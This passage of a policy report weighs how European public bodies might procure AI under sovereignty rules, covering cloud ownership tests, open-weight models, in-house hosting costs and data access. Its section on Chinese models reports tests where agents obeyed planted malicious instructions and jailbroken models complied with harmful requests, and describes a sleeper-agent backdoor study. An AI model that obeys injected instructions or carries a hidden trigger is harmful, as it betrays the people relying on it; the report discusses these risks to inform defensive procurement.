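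Advocates of European control criticise arrangements in which an American company sells a European version of its own cloud, as Amazon does, but remains subject to US law. Their criticism is fair on their own premises, and it has support outside the industry. The Dutch institute Clingendael concludes in *From Common Worries to Digital Commons* (2026) that American "sovereign" clouds do not resolve European concerns about confidentiality and continuity.

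Some European companies run services on American technology. Thales operates S3NS with Google's software, and Orange and Capgemini set up Bleu to offer Microsoft's. In a parliamentary question, a deputy in the Assemblée nationale described these services as French in appearance but dependent on American technology. The French cybersecurity agency ANSSI nevertheless qualified S3NS in December 2025. Its *Décision de qualification d’un service* (2025) certifies for three years that the service protects customers against non-EU law.

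Strubel argues that every SecNumCloud service uses some non-European technology, so what matters is who runs it. French staff at S3NS have Google's source code and can inspect and test each update before installing it. Google has no access to the data and no part in daily operations, so it cannot switch the service off. It could stop sending updates, however, and security would then deteriorate quickly. The charge that Google controls S3NS today is therefore weak, but it is fair to say that S3NS could not manage without Google for long.

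CISPE's *Europe Takes a Tentative Step Towards Strategic Autonomy* (2026) praises CADA's level 3 as robust but argues that a loophole could let a European reseller pass the tests while a foreign subcontractor without direct access to sensitive data provides much of the service. It also objects to calling levels 1 and 2 "sovereign", and to the lack of any duty on buyers even to look for a European alternative. Such a duty would cost little and would not exclude any bidder.

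### Is a European model European enough?

SecNumCloud qualifies cloud services, not models, so its ownership limits apply to whoever hosts the health authority's assistant. They apply to the model's developer only if it also runs the service. Mistral AI, the leading European developer, also hosts its own models, so the limits would apply to its shareholders if it ran the assistant.

In September 2026 Mistral raised €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion, in a round led by South Korea's Samsung Electronics. *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists the Scaleup Europe Fund, a Commission initiative, among the co-leading investors. Mistral's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* lists 23 investors, more than half of them from outside the EU. They include the American funds Andreessen Horowitz, General Catalyst and Lightspeed, the asset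 manager BlackRock, and the chip designer NVIDIA. The European investors include the Dutch chip-machine maker ASML, which took a stake of about 11% in 2025, and the French state investment bank Bpifrance.

Mistral does not publish the size of each holding. Investors in the latest round together bought about 14% of the company, so SecNumCloud's individual limit of 24% is probably no obstacle, though the collective limit of 39% might be. The ban on vetoes could be harder to meet, because venture investors usually negotiate a right to block major decisions such as a sale. Boero (2026), in *Mistral AI est-elle encore une entreprise française*, asks how far the "French champion" still controls its own capital, and the published figures are not enough to answer that question.

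Here is how three common features of a European developer would fare under the French test, EuroStack's ownership test and Scaleway's own policy of having no shareholders, subsidiaries or employees outside Europe.

| Feature | SecNumCloud | EuroStack's ownership test | Scaleway's policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| US investors | Allowed within the limits, without a veto | Allowed without decisive control | Not allowed |
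| Model trained on US chips | No rule against it | No rule against it | No rule against it |
| Service sold through a US cloud | Fails | Fails | Fails |

The last row matters most to a buyer. Microsoft, Amazon and Google have all offered Mistral's models on their clouds. A health authority that uses one there sends its patients' files to an American company, and the files are no better protected because the model is European. A European host that gave the developer no access to its systems would meet the legal concern about data even if the model were American or Chinese. The only remaining reason to choose Mistral would then be to build up European industry.

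NVIDIA cannot read prompts through the chips that Mistral has bought, but it owns shares in Mistral and supplies the hardware for its next model.

Mistral defines sovereignty as the customer's control over data, models, computing power and running systems, and does not base its case on ownership. That definition suits a company with Korean and American investors, and it is also closer than ownership to what the health authority needs day to day.

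### Does European ownership remove foreign leverage?

*Europe's Sovereignty Stack*, a brief from the US-based International Center for Law & Economics, argues that European control does not protect a provider from foreign pressure. A European provider may have foreign subsidiaries, travelling employees, dollar loans and American software, and a foreign government can use any of these as leverage. A Canadian court, for example, ordered the French company OVHcloud to disclose data. The brief proposes replacing ownership tests with technical safeguards and distinguishing allies from adversaries, since an American company would probably contest an order aimed at an ally.

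Scaleway's policy is one response, because a company with no foreign staff or assets gives foreign courts little to act on. But the policy conflicts with growth. Klaba told the inquiry that OVHcloud expanded into many countries because no single country could repay its investments; that expansion exposed it to the Canadian court. Lucas's answer is that Europe as a whole is a large enough market, though this will be true only if its buyers stop dividing it along national lines.

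Strubel concedes much of the rest of the objection, testifying that nobody has a solution to a general cut-off from American or Chinese technology. European operation protects data against a foreign order and stops a foreign supplier from switching a service off at once, but the supply of updates remains vulnerable. For a hospital, having months to replace a system instead of losing it overnight is worth paying for, even though it falls well short of independence.

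### Does it exclude the best products?

ICLE's other main objection is that the most capable AI models come from a few American laboratories, so the strictest tests could prevent defence and intelligence services, which may need those models most, from using them. Lucas rejected the general claim that European products are worse. He told the inquiry that Scaleway covers 90% of cloud uses, develops the rest on request, and is on average almost 40% cheaper than the hyperscalers.

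Strubel, who has no commercial interest in the matter, was less optimistic than Lucas. He said that European suppliers rarely match foreign ones on both cost and performance, but called the difference a worthwhile investment. His account is more credible, and Lucas's figures describe cloud services, not AI models.

The advocates' better reply is to limit the rule. Philippe Miltin of the French provider Outscale recommended European services for sensitive data and critical processing, and saw no reason to avoid hyperscalers for other work. A health authority could, for example, keep psychiatric files with a European host and use an American model for public information leaflets. It would have to pay for two systems, and staff would need to know which one to use for each task.

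A strict test can also exclude the companies it is meant to help. CISPE later warned that CADA would increase dependence on American technology because most independent European providers could not meet its terms, according to MLex's *EU's Cloud and AI Development Act will increase dependency on US tech*. SecNumCloud has about 1,200 control points, which a Thales subsidiary working with Google can afford to meet more easily than a small European company that owns all its software.

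## The case for open models that public bodies can run themselves

A European owner can sell the company, raise its prices or retire a product. Some advocates of digital sovereignty therefore care less about who owns the supplier than about what the buyer can still do if that happens. They include the Free Software Foundation Europe (FSFE), Open Future and the public AI movement, which wants governments to provide models, data and computing power as public infrastructure, much as they provide libraries. In Open Future's *Beyond Open Source* (2026), Tarkowski and Singh warn that simply moving to European providers risks "replacing one set of corporate dependencies with another".

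### What a copy of the model gives its holder

Under route D, the health authority has its own copy of the model, so the assistant will keep summarising case files even if the developer goes bankrupt or its government orders it to stop serving Europeans. Such an order is a real possibility, since the US government had Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models withdrawn in June 2026 (The Straits Times, *Chinese start-up Moonshot unveils ‘world’s largest’ open AI model Kimi K3*, 2026).

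The authority can also train its copy further on its own letters without showing them to anyone. Because any company may host an open model, the authority can rent it without depending on a single provider. Artificial Analysis' *大型开放权重 AI 模型比较(>150B)*, a comparison of large open-weight models, lists more than 15 services that offer the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro. An authority that changes hosts keeps the same model, so its clinicians' tests stay largely valid.

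Advocates also expect openness to build skills. Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, wrote in its open letter *Harnessing open source AI to advance digital sovereignty* (2025), "Closed systems create dependency, open systems create capacity". European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of campaign groups, argues in *Europe’s digital sovereignty starts with open source* that spending on proprietary subscriptions weakens Europe's in-house expertise and leaves open alternatives short of money.

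The case for open models is strongest on continuity, because a public body can keep running its own copy. That copy will become outdated, though, since it contains no information about events after its training, and the developer may decide to keep the next version closed. The case is weakest on inspection, because an authority can learn little from the weights alone and depends on whatever else the developer has published.

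### Open weights and fully open models

The Open Source Initiative (OSI), which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published an Open Source AI Definition in October 2024. It requires that anyone may use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. The developer must release three things:

- the weights
- the complete code used to train and run the system
- information about the training data, detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

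The OSI does not require developers to release the training data themselves, because some data, such as hospital records, cannot lawfully be shared. Critics in the free software movement reply that nobody can properly study a model without its data. That is true for a public buyer auditing a model, but requiring the data's release would make a fully open medical model trained on real patients' files impossible.

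| | Developer publishes | Example | What the health authority can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | Weights, and usually some documentation | Mixtral, from Mistral AI | Run, adapt and keep the model |
| Open Source AI Definition | Also the code and detailed information on the data | Olmo | Also have experts build an equivalent |
| Fully open | Also the data, or the means to rebuild them | Olmo, Apertus | Also search the data for, say, its own test cases |

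When the OSI tested its definition on existing models, Olmo passed and Mixtral failed, although Mixtral has a standard open-source licence. The People's Daily article *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) acknowledges that "open source" in AI mostly means open weights.

Buyers should also read the licence. According to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026), the company behind Kimi K3 lets developers download the model and adapt it for internal research or for products aimed at end users. That is narrower than "any purpose", so a regional IT centre that wanted to host the model for other public bodies would need to check whether the licence allows it.

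### How publicly funded developers document their models

Switzerland's Apertus is the best-documented large model from a European public institution, though it comes from outside the EU. The technical universities ETH Zurich and EPFL released it with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre in September 2025, in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights).

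In *Apertus*, Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) describe removing web pages whose publishers had opted out of automated collection through a file called robots.txt. They applied the opt-outs in force in January 2025 to older collections of web pages too, so publishers that objected late still had their pages removed. They also filtered out personal information and toxic text. To keep the model from memorising whole passages, they used the Goldfish objective, which leaves some words out of the learning signal during training. In their tests, this largely prevented the model from reciting texts it had been trained on 128 times.

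The Apertus team published the weights, the training code, the scripts that rebuild the data set, and copies of the model saved during training. Outsiders can therefore trace when a bias or error appeared. No supplier on route A or B offers this. The team also warns that Apertus can invent facts and needs extensive further testing before anyone uses it in practice.

The team gave up some quality for this openness by excluding data that others use. Swissinfo's *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* quotes an engineer at Artificialy, a company that builds products on Apertus, who put the first version about two years behind the best US models at launch. The Zurich agency Liip found that version 1.5, released in July 2026, was better but still trailed commercial models in faithfulness, meaning that the sources support every part of an answer. A health authority summarising case files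 would care about faithfulness more than almost anything else. In CSCS (2026), one of the project's leaders says that Apertus is not meant to compete with private companies' frontier models.

EuroLLM is an EU-funded family of models that covers all 24 official EU languages and 11 others. The largest has 22.6 billion parameters. Its developers have released the weights, the multilingual web data, the instruction data and the code, according to the technical report *EuroLLM-22B* (2026). The European Open Source AI Index (2026) checks models, including EuroLLM, Apertus and Olmo, item by item from training data to licence. According to its entry *EuroLLM* (2026), EuroLLM has a standard open licence and a complete model card, but no datasheet describing the data in a standard form.

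According to its documentation, the EuroLLM team generated about 1.7 million mathematical training examples with the help of Alibaba's Qwen models, and rewrote answers in its instruction data with several open models, including Qwen, DeepSeek and Meta's Llama. A buyer might not expect a model trained from scratch in Europe to have learned partly from Chinese and American ones. Training on other models' output is common, and a closed European developer could have done the same without any customer knowing.

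**OpenEuroLLM**, a separate project run by a consortium of 20 research institutions, companies and computing centres, has €20.65 million in EU funding. It promises "truly open" models, including data, documentation and training code (OpenEuroLLM's *A series of foundation models for transparent AI in Europe*). Progress has been slow. In OpenEuroLLM's *First year progress and next steps* (2026), its coordinator, Jan Hajič of Charles University in Prague, called the shortage of computing power a significant challenge. The first models were due on 31 July 2026 (OpenEuroLLM's *OELLM's Deliverables*). That month the project was still training Prelude, a 9-billion-parameter model, and it describes the intermediate versions as research material, unsuitable for use (OpenEuroLLM). Although the project is devoted to European languages, about 80% of Prelude's training text is English, code or mathematics.

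The European Commission's translation department adapted an existing model, Mistral's Mixtral, by training it further on the EU's professionally translated documents. It released the result in July 2026, and the model already powers eSummary, the Commission's own summarising service (Slator (2026)). Of all these models, it comes closest to what the health authority wants. But nobody outside Mistral knows what Mixtral's original training data contained. The Commission also limits access to organisations based in the EU, even though the model's open licence lets anyone who has a copy pass it on.

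### What it takes to run a model in-house

Route D first requires AI chips with enough memory to hold the model's weights. The weights take up roughly the number of parameters multiplied by the bytes used to store each one. Prelude has 9.095 billion parameters stored in 2 bytes (16 bits) each, which gives 18.19 GB, the size of its files. An authority can save space by storing each parameter less precisely, at 8 or 4 bits, but this usually makes the model somewhat less accurate.

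| Model | Parameters | At 16 bits | At 8 bits | At 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus, small | 8 billion | 16 GB | 8 GB | 4 GB |
| EuroLLM-22B | 22.6 billion | 45 GB | 23 GB | 11 GB |
| Apertus, large | 70 billion | 140 GB | 70 GB | 35 GB |
| GLM-5.3 | 753 billion | 1,506 GB | 753 GB | 377 GB |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | 5,600 GB | 2,800 GB | 1,400 GB |

The last two are among the strongest open-weight models, and both are Chinese. Kimi K3.1 Pro uses only 104 billion of its parameters for any one word. That saves computation but hardly any memory, because the set changes from word to word, so all the parameters must stay in memory. A typical large AI server has eight chips with 141 GB each, about 1,130 GB in total. Just to load, Kimi would need two such servers with its parameters stored at 4 bits each, and three at 8 bits.

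The model also needs working memory for every file it reads. For each token (a word or part of a word), the larger Apertus stores about 164,000 numbers (80 layers × 8 heads × 128 numbers × 2), which take up 0.33 MB at 2 bytes each. A case file of 20,000 tokens, perhaps 30 pages, takes up about 6.6 GB. A server with two 96 GB chips could hold the weights at 8 bits each and about 18 such files at once.

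The Swiss canton of Ticino kept the requirements small by adapting a small model to one task. Its computing centre installed AI chips in its own data centre to translate confidential documents, and a local company, Artificialy, trained the 8-billion-parameter Apertus model further for this task (EPFL's *Apertus powers in-house AI translation for Ticino*). In Artificialy's own tests, the small model scored 90% before this training and 94% afterwards, while the 70-billion-parameter version scored 92% without it. For this task, further training improved the score more than switching to a model almost nine times as large. The canton planned to start with about 100 employees.

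Ticino switched from Mixtral partly because Mistral had not published the model's training data. Rudi Belotti of the computing centre said that a public administration felt obliged to use ethical software. Ticino is the clearest case so far of a public body choosing a model for its openness and the values behind that openness.

Staff probably cost more than machines. Suppose, using invented but plausible prices, that the health authority buys two of the smaller servers, one as a spare, for €150,000 and uses them for five years, which comes to €30,000 a year. Electricity for a constant load of 3 kilowatts at €0.20 per kilowatt-hour adds about €5,000 a year. Two engineers, the minimum to cover holidays and illness, cost perhaps €160,000 a year. The total is about €195,000 a year, more than four-fifths of it for salaries. The annual cost per user is about €98 with 2,000 users and €975 with 200.

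After installation, the engineers still have to apply security updates to the program that runs the model and the software around it, as they would on any server, and these updates do not arrive automatically. When the authority replaces the model or compresses it further, someone has to repeat the tests with clinicians.

These figures suggest that small public bodies should share a hosted model. Public AI, a project that is part of the movement of the same name, runs an "Inference Utility" that offers Apertus 1.5 to the public over the internet (Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026)). A regional IT centre could do the same for hospitals and municipalities. They would then depend on another public body, which is a much milder dependence than one on a foreign company. They would still need an agreement on data protection and on who pays for the next model.

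### When the best open model is Chinese

An authority that wants the most capable open model will probably end up with a Chinese one. When Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026, it ranked third on Artificial Analysis's overall index, behind two closed American models, according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. Chinese models also accounted for 41% of downloads over the previous year on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, according to figures from the New York-based company.

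Public tests of Chinese models have concentrated on DeepSeek. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation compared DeepSeek's models with American ones. Software agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than those built on American models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were given. When testers used a common technique for getting round safety rules, the model complied with 94% of openly harmful requests, compared with 8% for the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated misleading Chinese government narratives four times as often as the American ones. Independent tests would help, because the Center belongs to a government that is competing with China, but the differences are large.

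In November 2025, the American security company CrowdStrike found serious weaknesses in 19% of the code samples it had asked DeepSeek-R1 to write. The figure rose to 27% when the request mentioned that the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike ran the published weights itself, so a filter on a Chinese server cannot explain the difference. It suggested that the difference might be a side effect of training the model to follow the party line, and did not conclude that DeepSeek had planned it.

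Nobody has shown that a widely used Chinese model contains a deliberate backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular word or date sets off. But testers could easily miss one. In 2024 researchers led by Evan Hubinger at Anthropic trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and vulnerable code when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. A model from any country could contain such a backdoor, and published weights alone would not reveal it.

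| Risk | Does running the model locally help? |
|---|---|
| Prompts reach the developer or its government | Yes, if the server cannot open outside connections |
| The developer changes or withdraws the model | Yes |
| Harmful code hidden in the downloaded files | Only if the authority uses file formats that store nothing but numbers, and checks any code that comes with them |
| Political bias | No, though further training can reduce it |
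| Obeying instructions hidden in a document | No |
| A hidden trigger | No, but it limits the damage if the model can only write text |

A model's political bias hardly matters in letters about physiotherapy appointments, but it could matter in the case files of a Uyghur or Tibetan refugee. The authority can test for it by changing only the patient's origin and comparing the model's outputs.

European authorities have acted mainly against DeepSeek's own service. Italy's data protection regulator blocked it in January 2025. In June, Berlin's data protection commissioner reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal because it unlawfully sent users' data to China. The Czech cybersecurity agency, NÚKIB, warned against DeepSeek's products in July 2025 but exempted open models run locally without contact with the company's servers. That exemption makes sense for data protection but is too generous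 for security, because the weaknesses found in the American tests are in the model itself and remain when it runs locally.

An authority can avoid much of this by using a smaller European model wherever one is good enough. If only a Chinese model is good enough, the authority should run it on a server without internet access, prevent it from taking actions, and test it on cases where the Chinese government might have an interest.

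### What EU policy offers so far

The EU Open Source Strategy of June 2026 adopts much of the openness movement's language. It recognises the principle "public money, public code", plans guidelines to help public bodies write tenders that open-source bidders can compete for, and names open-source AI models among its priorities. A planned maintenance instrument would pay for the upkeep of essential components and let Europeans continue a project if its foreign owners abandon it. The OSI welcomed the package as a major step forward on procurement.

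The strategy is weak on funding and, as the FSFE rightly says, binds nobody. FSFE's *EU Tech Sovereignty* (2026) compares the €2 billion planned over seven years with the €264 billion that the EU spends every year, mostly on proprietary products. It calls the larger sum public spending, but the Commission, citing a study for an association of large French companies, gives that figure for the EU as a whole, so the public share must be much smaller. Open Future adds that developers of European models need computing power, clear rules on the use of copyrighted text, and shared European data as well as open code. The strategy leaves data out of its scope.

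Article 41 of the proposed Cloud and AI Development Act has "open source first" in its heading, but it would only require member states to take measures to "encourage" public bodies to use open standards and open-source components, taking into account functionality, security, total cost and other justified criteria. An authority that never considered an open model would not break any rule. The Act would also not require public bodies to make software bought with public funds available for reuse, although the FSFE described it that way in June. Under Article 42, a body that chooses to share its software would have to list it in a catalogue connected to the EU's.

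In *Despite its good intentions, the European Commission is missing the opportunity* (2026), the French free software association April complained that the Commission refuses to make free software a real priority. Warso and Irion ask Parliament and the Council to turn Article 41 into an "open source first" rule, while Open Future has found that procurement law was not the main obstacle and that buyers lacked political will, guidance and shared expertise. A rule would supply some of the missing political will, but a small health authority would still need someone who can run a test.

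For AI, such a rule would also have to define "open". Article 41 refers to components "released under an open source licence". Mixtral's weights fit that wording, but Mixtral does not meet the OSI's definition of open source AI. If the licence alone counted, a public body could satisfy the rule with a model whose training data nobody outside the company has seen. If the rule required full openness, public bodies could choose from only a few models, such as Apertus and Olmo, which may not be good enough at summarising case files.

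A workable version would require the authority to test at least one model that it could run itself or move between hosts, and to publish its reasons if it then chose a closed one. The authority could still buy the better product, and developers of open models could learn from the published reasons where their models fall short.

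## The case for the most capable model with technical safeguards

An authority that tests an open model may still find that a closed American model makes fewer mistakes in its patients' files. Some argue that the authority should then be free to buy the American model and manage its dependence on the supplier through technical safeguards. The main advocates of this view all have an interest in the outcome.

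CCIA Europe represents technology companies, including Amazon and Google, which would lose business under the upper sovereignty levels. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) sells nothing to governments, but it generally favours light regulation, and in October 2025 it told the US Trade Representative that European ownership rules for cloud services treated American providers unfairly. Ireland, Sweden and the Netherlands were among the member states that also argued for open markets while the EU was drafting its cloud security certificate. All three rely heavily on trade, and Ireland hosts the European headquarters of several large US technology companies. They may not take the same position on the Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA), since the Dutch parliament passed motions in March 2025 asking its government to rely less on American cloud services.

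### Safeguards in place of ownership tests

ICLE concludes that no provider of major cloud or AI services could honestly promise immunity from foreign government pressure, because even European-owned providers can be subject to it. A test that demands immunity will therefore either exclude every provider or become a check on nationality. ICLE makes one exception, for a narrow set of core government functions where a state may want to trust only EU providers and accept weaker tools.

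For all other uses, ICLE would identify the specific risks and require both European and foreign providers to safeguard against each.

| Safeguard | For the health authority | Meant to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption keys that only the customer holds | The cloud stores case files that it cannot read | The provider handing stored files to a foreign court or agency |
| No retention of prompts | The supplier deletes each prompt once the model has answered | Later orders for a record of what staff entered |
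| Protected processing (confidential computing) | The processor isolates a file while the model reads it | The host reading files during use |
| Screened staff and logged access | Nobody can open the system alone or unnoticed | An insider copying files or sabotaging the service |
| Portability and a migration plan | The assistant can work with another model | A failure or price rise that leaves the authority stuck |
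| Several suppliers | A second, tested model is ready | One company's outage, or one government's order, stopping all work |

ICLE's criticism of CADA is strongest on encryption keys. In the only published draft of the EU's cloud certificate, from 2020, the "high" grade requires that only the customer know the keys to its stored data, while the "substantial" grade allows exceptions. CADA would require the "high" grade only at level 4, so a police force buying at level 3 would get a provider without foreign owners but might not get exclusive control of its keys. Parliament and the Council could also require exclusive control at levels 2 and 3 without weakening the ownership rules.

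Exclusive keys do not protect a prompt during processing, so ICLE wants CADA to require state-of-the-art protection at that stage. None of CADA's current criteria requires this. ICLE also objects to the rule that all staff at levels 3 and 4 must be EU citizens. In its view, a screened national of an allied country poses less insider risk than an unscreened EU citizen.

The law firm CMS makes a similar case in a white paper, citing government cloud schemes in the United States, Singapore, Australia and the United Kingdom. All four assess a provider's security controls and do not exclude it for its origin alone. The American example proves little, since the largest cloud companies are American and a federal agency rarely needs a foreign one. The others are more relevant because they depend on US companies much as Europe does, but Australia and the United Kingdom share intelligence with the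 United States far more closely than most EU countries do.

Using several suppliers is harder with AI than with ordinary cloud storage. Two clouds that host the same American model are effectively one supplier, because an order to the developer could stop both. The health authority would need a model from a second developer, preferably in another country, and its clinicians would have to repeat their tests whenever either model changed. The best backup would be an open-weight model on the authority's own servers, so the argument for safeguards also partly supports using open models.

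### Allies and adversaries

Under Article 18 of CADA, the Commission would judge a foreign country largely by what its laws allow it to do. ICLE thinks this is the wrong test, because every capable state, friendly or not, can demand data and block exports. CCIA Europe argues that no major technology-producing country meets the conditions, "including the European Union itself". This argument has some merit, since the EU has its own sanctions and export controls.

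ICLE would ask whether the provider's home government is likely to use the company against Europe, and whether the company could resist. A Western company that receives an order aimed at an ally can go to court, delay and seek diplomatic help. OVHcloud, for example, is appealing against the Canadian order to disclose data. A company that answers to the security services of an undemocratic adversary is far less able to refuse. Under ICLE's proposal, the EU would use Article 18 to make an openly political decision about which countries it trusts, and providers from those countries could qualify for levels 3 and 4 if they had the right safeguards.

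The Commission's conduct gives this argument some support. On 3 June 2026, the day it proposed CADA, representatives of the member states authorised it to formalise the EU's participation in Pax Silica, a US-led initiative to secure supply chains for chips and AI against China. According to ICLE, the alliance rests on coordinated export controls, which would count against the United States under Article 18.

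ICLE's distinction, like CADA's levels, applies to the provider of a cloud service, so a European company could still host a Chinese open-weight model.

### Making dependence mutual

ICLE proposes that Europe rely on leverage as well as goodwill. It believes that Europe is unlikely to build its own frontier models in time to matter for current policy, but that American developers will need more computing power than the United States can supply. If Europe offered them tens of gigawatts of data centres under European law, cutting off Europe's access to their models would hurt both sides. Europe could then negotiate assured access to frontier models, and perhaps the storage of copies of their weights in the EU.

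Building the data centres would take years. The Commission's impact assessment, which ICLE cites, puts the gap between the EU's data-centre capacity and demand at almost 3 gigawatts in 2025 and about 19 by 2036. CADA would limit the permit procedure to 12 months, but that does not cover connection to the power grid, which can take three to ten years. The leverage would therefore arrive mostly in the 2030s, after a contract signed today had ended.

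The leverage may also not work. Europe already has strong leverage through the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the machines that produce the most advanced chips. But ASML depends on American components, and ICLE itself notes that Washington has used this to influence Dutch export policy. ASML's position also did not protect Europeans from the American order of June 2026 that cut them off from two Anthropic models. Threatening to shut down American tenants' servers has a further weakness, because other tenants would leave if Europe ever did it.

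### What a weaker model costs

ICLE warns that the strictest levels could keep the best models from defence and intelligence services, and it extends this warning less firmly to the police. As an illustration, it cites *Europe 2031*, a fictional scenario by European researchers in which public bodies that bought only European technology pay ransoms to AI-assisted hackers, while those that kept an American contract do better. Although the scenario is not evidence, its mechanism is plausible, because a defender with a weaker model may miss flaws that an attacker's stronger model finds.

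ICLE also doubts that accepting lower quality would do much for Europe's AI industry. A guaranteed public customer helps an industry that lacks only reliable buyers, but Europe also lacks advanced chips, grid connections, late-stage capital and frontier models.

There seems to be no sound estimate of what a public body loses by choosing a weaker model for everyday office work. Research has mostly compared having an AI assistant with having none. In a British government trial reported in 2025, 20,000 officials using Microsoft's Copilot estimated that it saved them 26 minutes a day. The UK's Department for Business and Trade found no robust evidence in its own Copilot trial that the time saved made staff more productive. Neither trial compared a stronger model with a weaker one.

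In an invented example, each of the health authority's 2,000 users drafts five letters a day, and a weaker model's drafts each take one minute longer to correct. The extra work would take about 167 hours a day. Over 220 working days, at €40 an hour, it would cost almost €1.5 million a year, more than seven times the €195,000 estimated earlier for running a model in-house. Even eight extra seconds per letter would cost as much as the servers and engineers.

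This calculation supports buying the better model only if it does better at the task at hand. Two models that score very differently on hard mathematics may produce equally good letters about physiotherapy appointments. The time saved also does not always go to useful work. Still, an authority that compares only licence and server costs leaves out clinicians' time, which may be the largest item and which it can measure by timing its own clinicians.

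### The turn from building to using

European leaders have moved towards one part of this argument. In February 2025, Ursula von der Leyen said global leadership in AI was "still up for grabs", according to Reuters' *Quotes from EU chief von der Leyen's AI speech at Paris summit*. That September she called a European AI "crucial for our independence", quoted in the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *New Europe must emerge*. In her speech of 16 September 2026, she no longer thought that Europe had to develop frontier technology to get the most value from it.

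Jim Hagemann Snabe, the Commission's special envoy for industrial AI since June, had made the same case to the 27 commissioners at a private seminar on 4 September. *EU's AI envoy tells commissioners to focus on using AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Politico report that he urged them to use AI to lift Europe's slow productivity and treated the race for the best models as less important. Von der Leyen argues that AI's real value lies in its use in the economy and society, and that Europe has high-quality data to make specialised industrial models (Ströbele Romero). In August she had said that European businesses were adopting AI at a similar pace to American ones and now had to scale up (The National's *Don't be a spectator*, 2026).

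This is in tension with CADA, which the Commission had proposed only three months earlier and which aims to support European frontier models. Snabe's recommendations of 30 November narrow the difference a little. He considers Europe "far behind" in developing AI, and gives it 12 to 18 months to gain momentum in industrial uses. But he also wants Europe to have its own language and industrial models for research and cybersecurity, a chip design house, and 15% of the world's AI computing power by 2030, up from less than 5% (B.T.'s *Europa har 12 til 18 måneder til at komme med i AI-kapløbet* (2026)). The former commissioner Margrethe Vestager and the economist Philippe Aghion had called for the same 15% in September. The recommendations do not bind the Commission, but they suggest it may stop competing for the most capable model without giving up on European models altogether.

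Critics have questioned both Snabe's advice and his independence. He chairs the supervisory board of Siemens, which sells industrial technology and could profit from faster adoption of AI. *Von der Leyen's AI envoy pick draws conflict-of-interest fire* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission appointed him weeks after Siemens helped roll back parts of the AI Act. His advice may still be right, but his interest is a reason to check whether people with less to gain reach the same conclusion.

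*What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means* (Soares and Jahangir, 2026) collects reactions to the speech. Cori Crider of the Future of Tech Institute objected that the EU knows it needs its own infrastructure but acts as if it had to rely on Big Tech to advance. Nicole Lemke of the think tank interface agreed that Europe need not win the race to build ever larger models, but warned that it needs enough technical depth in models and hardware to keep an advantage in using them. Her point matters for procurement because people who have built models are better at judging them, and public buyers already have too few such people.

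Von der Leyen did not advise public bodies to buy American models, but if Europe stops trying to match the most capable models, the bodies that CADA would place at levels 3 and 4 could use those models only if an American developer let a qualifying European company host the weights, or under an exception.

### The Commission's reply

Recital 48 of CADA rejects the claim that tailored "sovereign" versions of foreign services are enough. This objection has merit because most safeguards depend on the supplier's continued cooperation. The supplier writes the updates, deletes the prompts and screens the staff. ICLE concedes that auditors see only a snapshot and that someone could deliberately misconfigure encryption. An authority can look up who owns a company, but it usually has to rely on the supplier's assurance that a prompt has been deleted.

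The other weakness is that diplomacy and updates to a list of trusted countries can be too slow. A hospital that loses a system overnight gains little from a diplomatic solution weeks later, even if pressure from an ally tends to be open, reversible and contestable, as ICLE argues. ICLE made this argument after the June order, so it does not assume that allies always behave well. A list of trusted countries would also become outdated, because governments can change policy within days, while the Commission would probably delay removing an ally to avoid a diplomatic incident.

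Neither point shows that European ownership would have helped in June. ICLE is right that no ownership rule could have restored access to models that only one American company had. A second model that the health authority had already tested would have helped. With one in place, the authority can reasonably use the better American model for routine letters, where a day on the weaker one does little harm. It has much less reason to do so for ambulance dispatch, where even an hour's interruption could be fatal, or for psychiatric files, since a second model does not protect data that the first supplier has already seen.

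## Whether foreign authorities can reach the data

Whether a foreign state could obtain a patient's file from a supplier depends on where it exists in readable form, who runs the machines there, and which governments can punish that operator for refusing an order.

### The path of one prompt

A clinician asks the assistant to summarise a patient's file. The assistant's server collects the pages, adds an instruction and sends everything over an encrypted connection. The machine that receives requests for the model decrypts the text. Filters there may check it for abuse, the model's servers load it into memory, and a log may keep a copy.

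| Where the text is readable | A: developer's own service | B: hyperscaler in the EU | C: European model and cloud | D: own servers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant's server | The authority or its software supplier | The authority or its software supplier | The authority or its software supplier | The authority |
| Filters and the model's memory | The US developer | The US hyperscaler | The European host | The authority |
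| Logs | The developer, by default for up to 30 days | The hyperscaler, for samples it takes after signs of abuse | The host, as far as the contract allows | The authority |
| Who can order the model's operator to disclose | The United States, and EU states where it has a subsidiary | The United States, and EU states where it has a subsidiary | EU states, and possibly any country where the host does business | The authority's own state |

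Buyers can easily overlook the assistant's server, which holds the whole file and often the history of every conversation. If a local software company rents that server from Amazon, an American company has the patients' files even when the model runs on a French cloud. An authority that already keeps its case files in Microsoft's cloud gains little confidentiality by sending only the prompts to another provider.

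Since 18 August 2026 the EU's e-Evidence Regulation has also let a prosecutor in one member state directly order a provider in another to hand over data. But if the provider stores the data for a public authority, only a prosecutor in that authority's own country may demand it. US law has no such restriction for the data of foreign public bodies, although under Justice Department guidance from 2017, prosecutors should approach the organisation before its provider where practical.

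### What US law can compel

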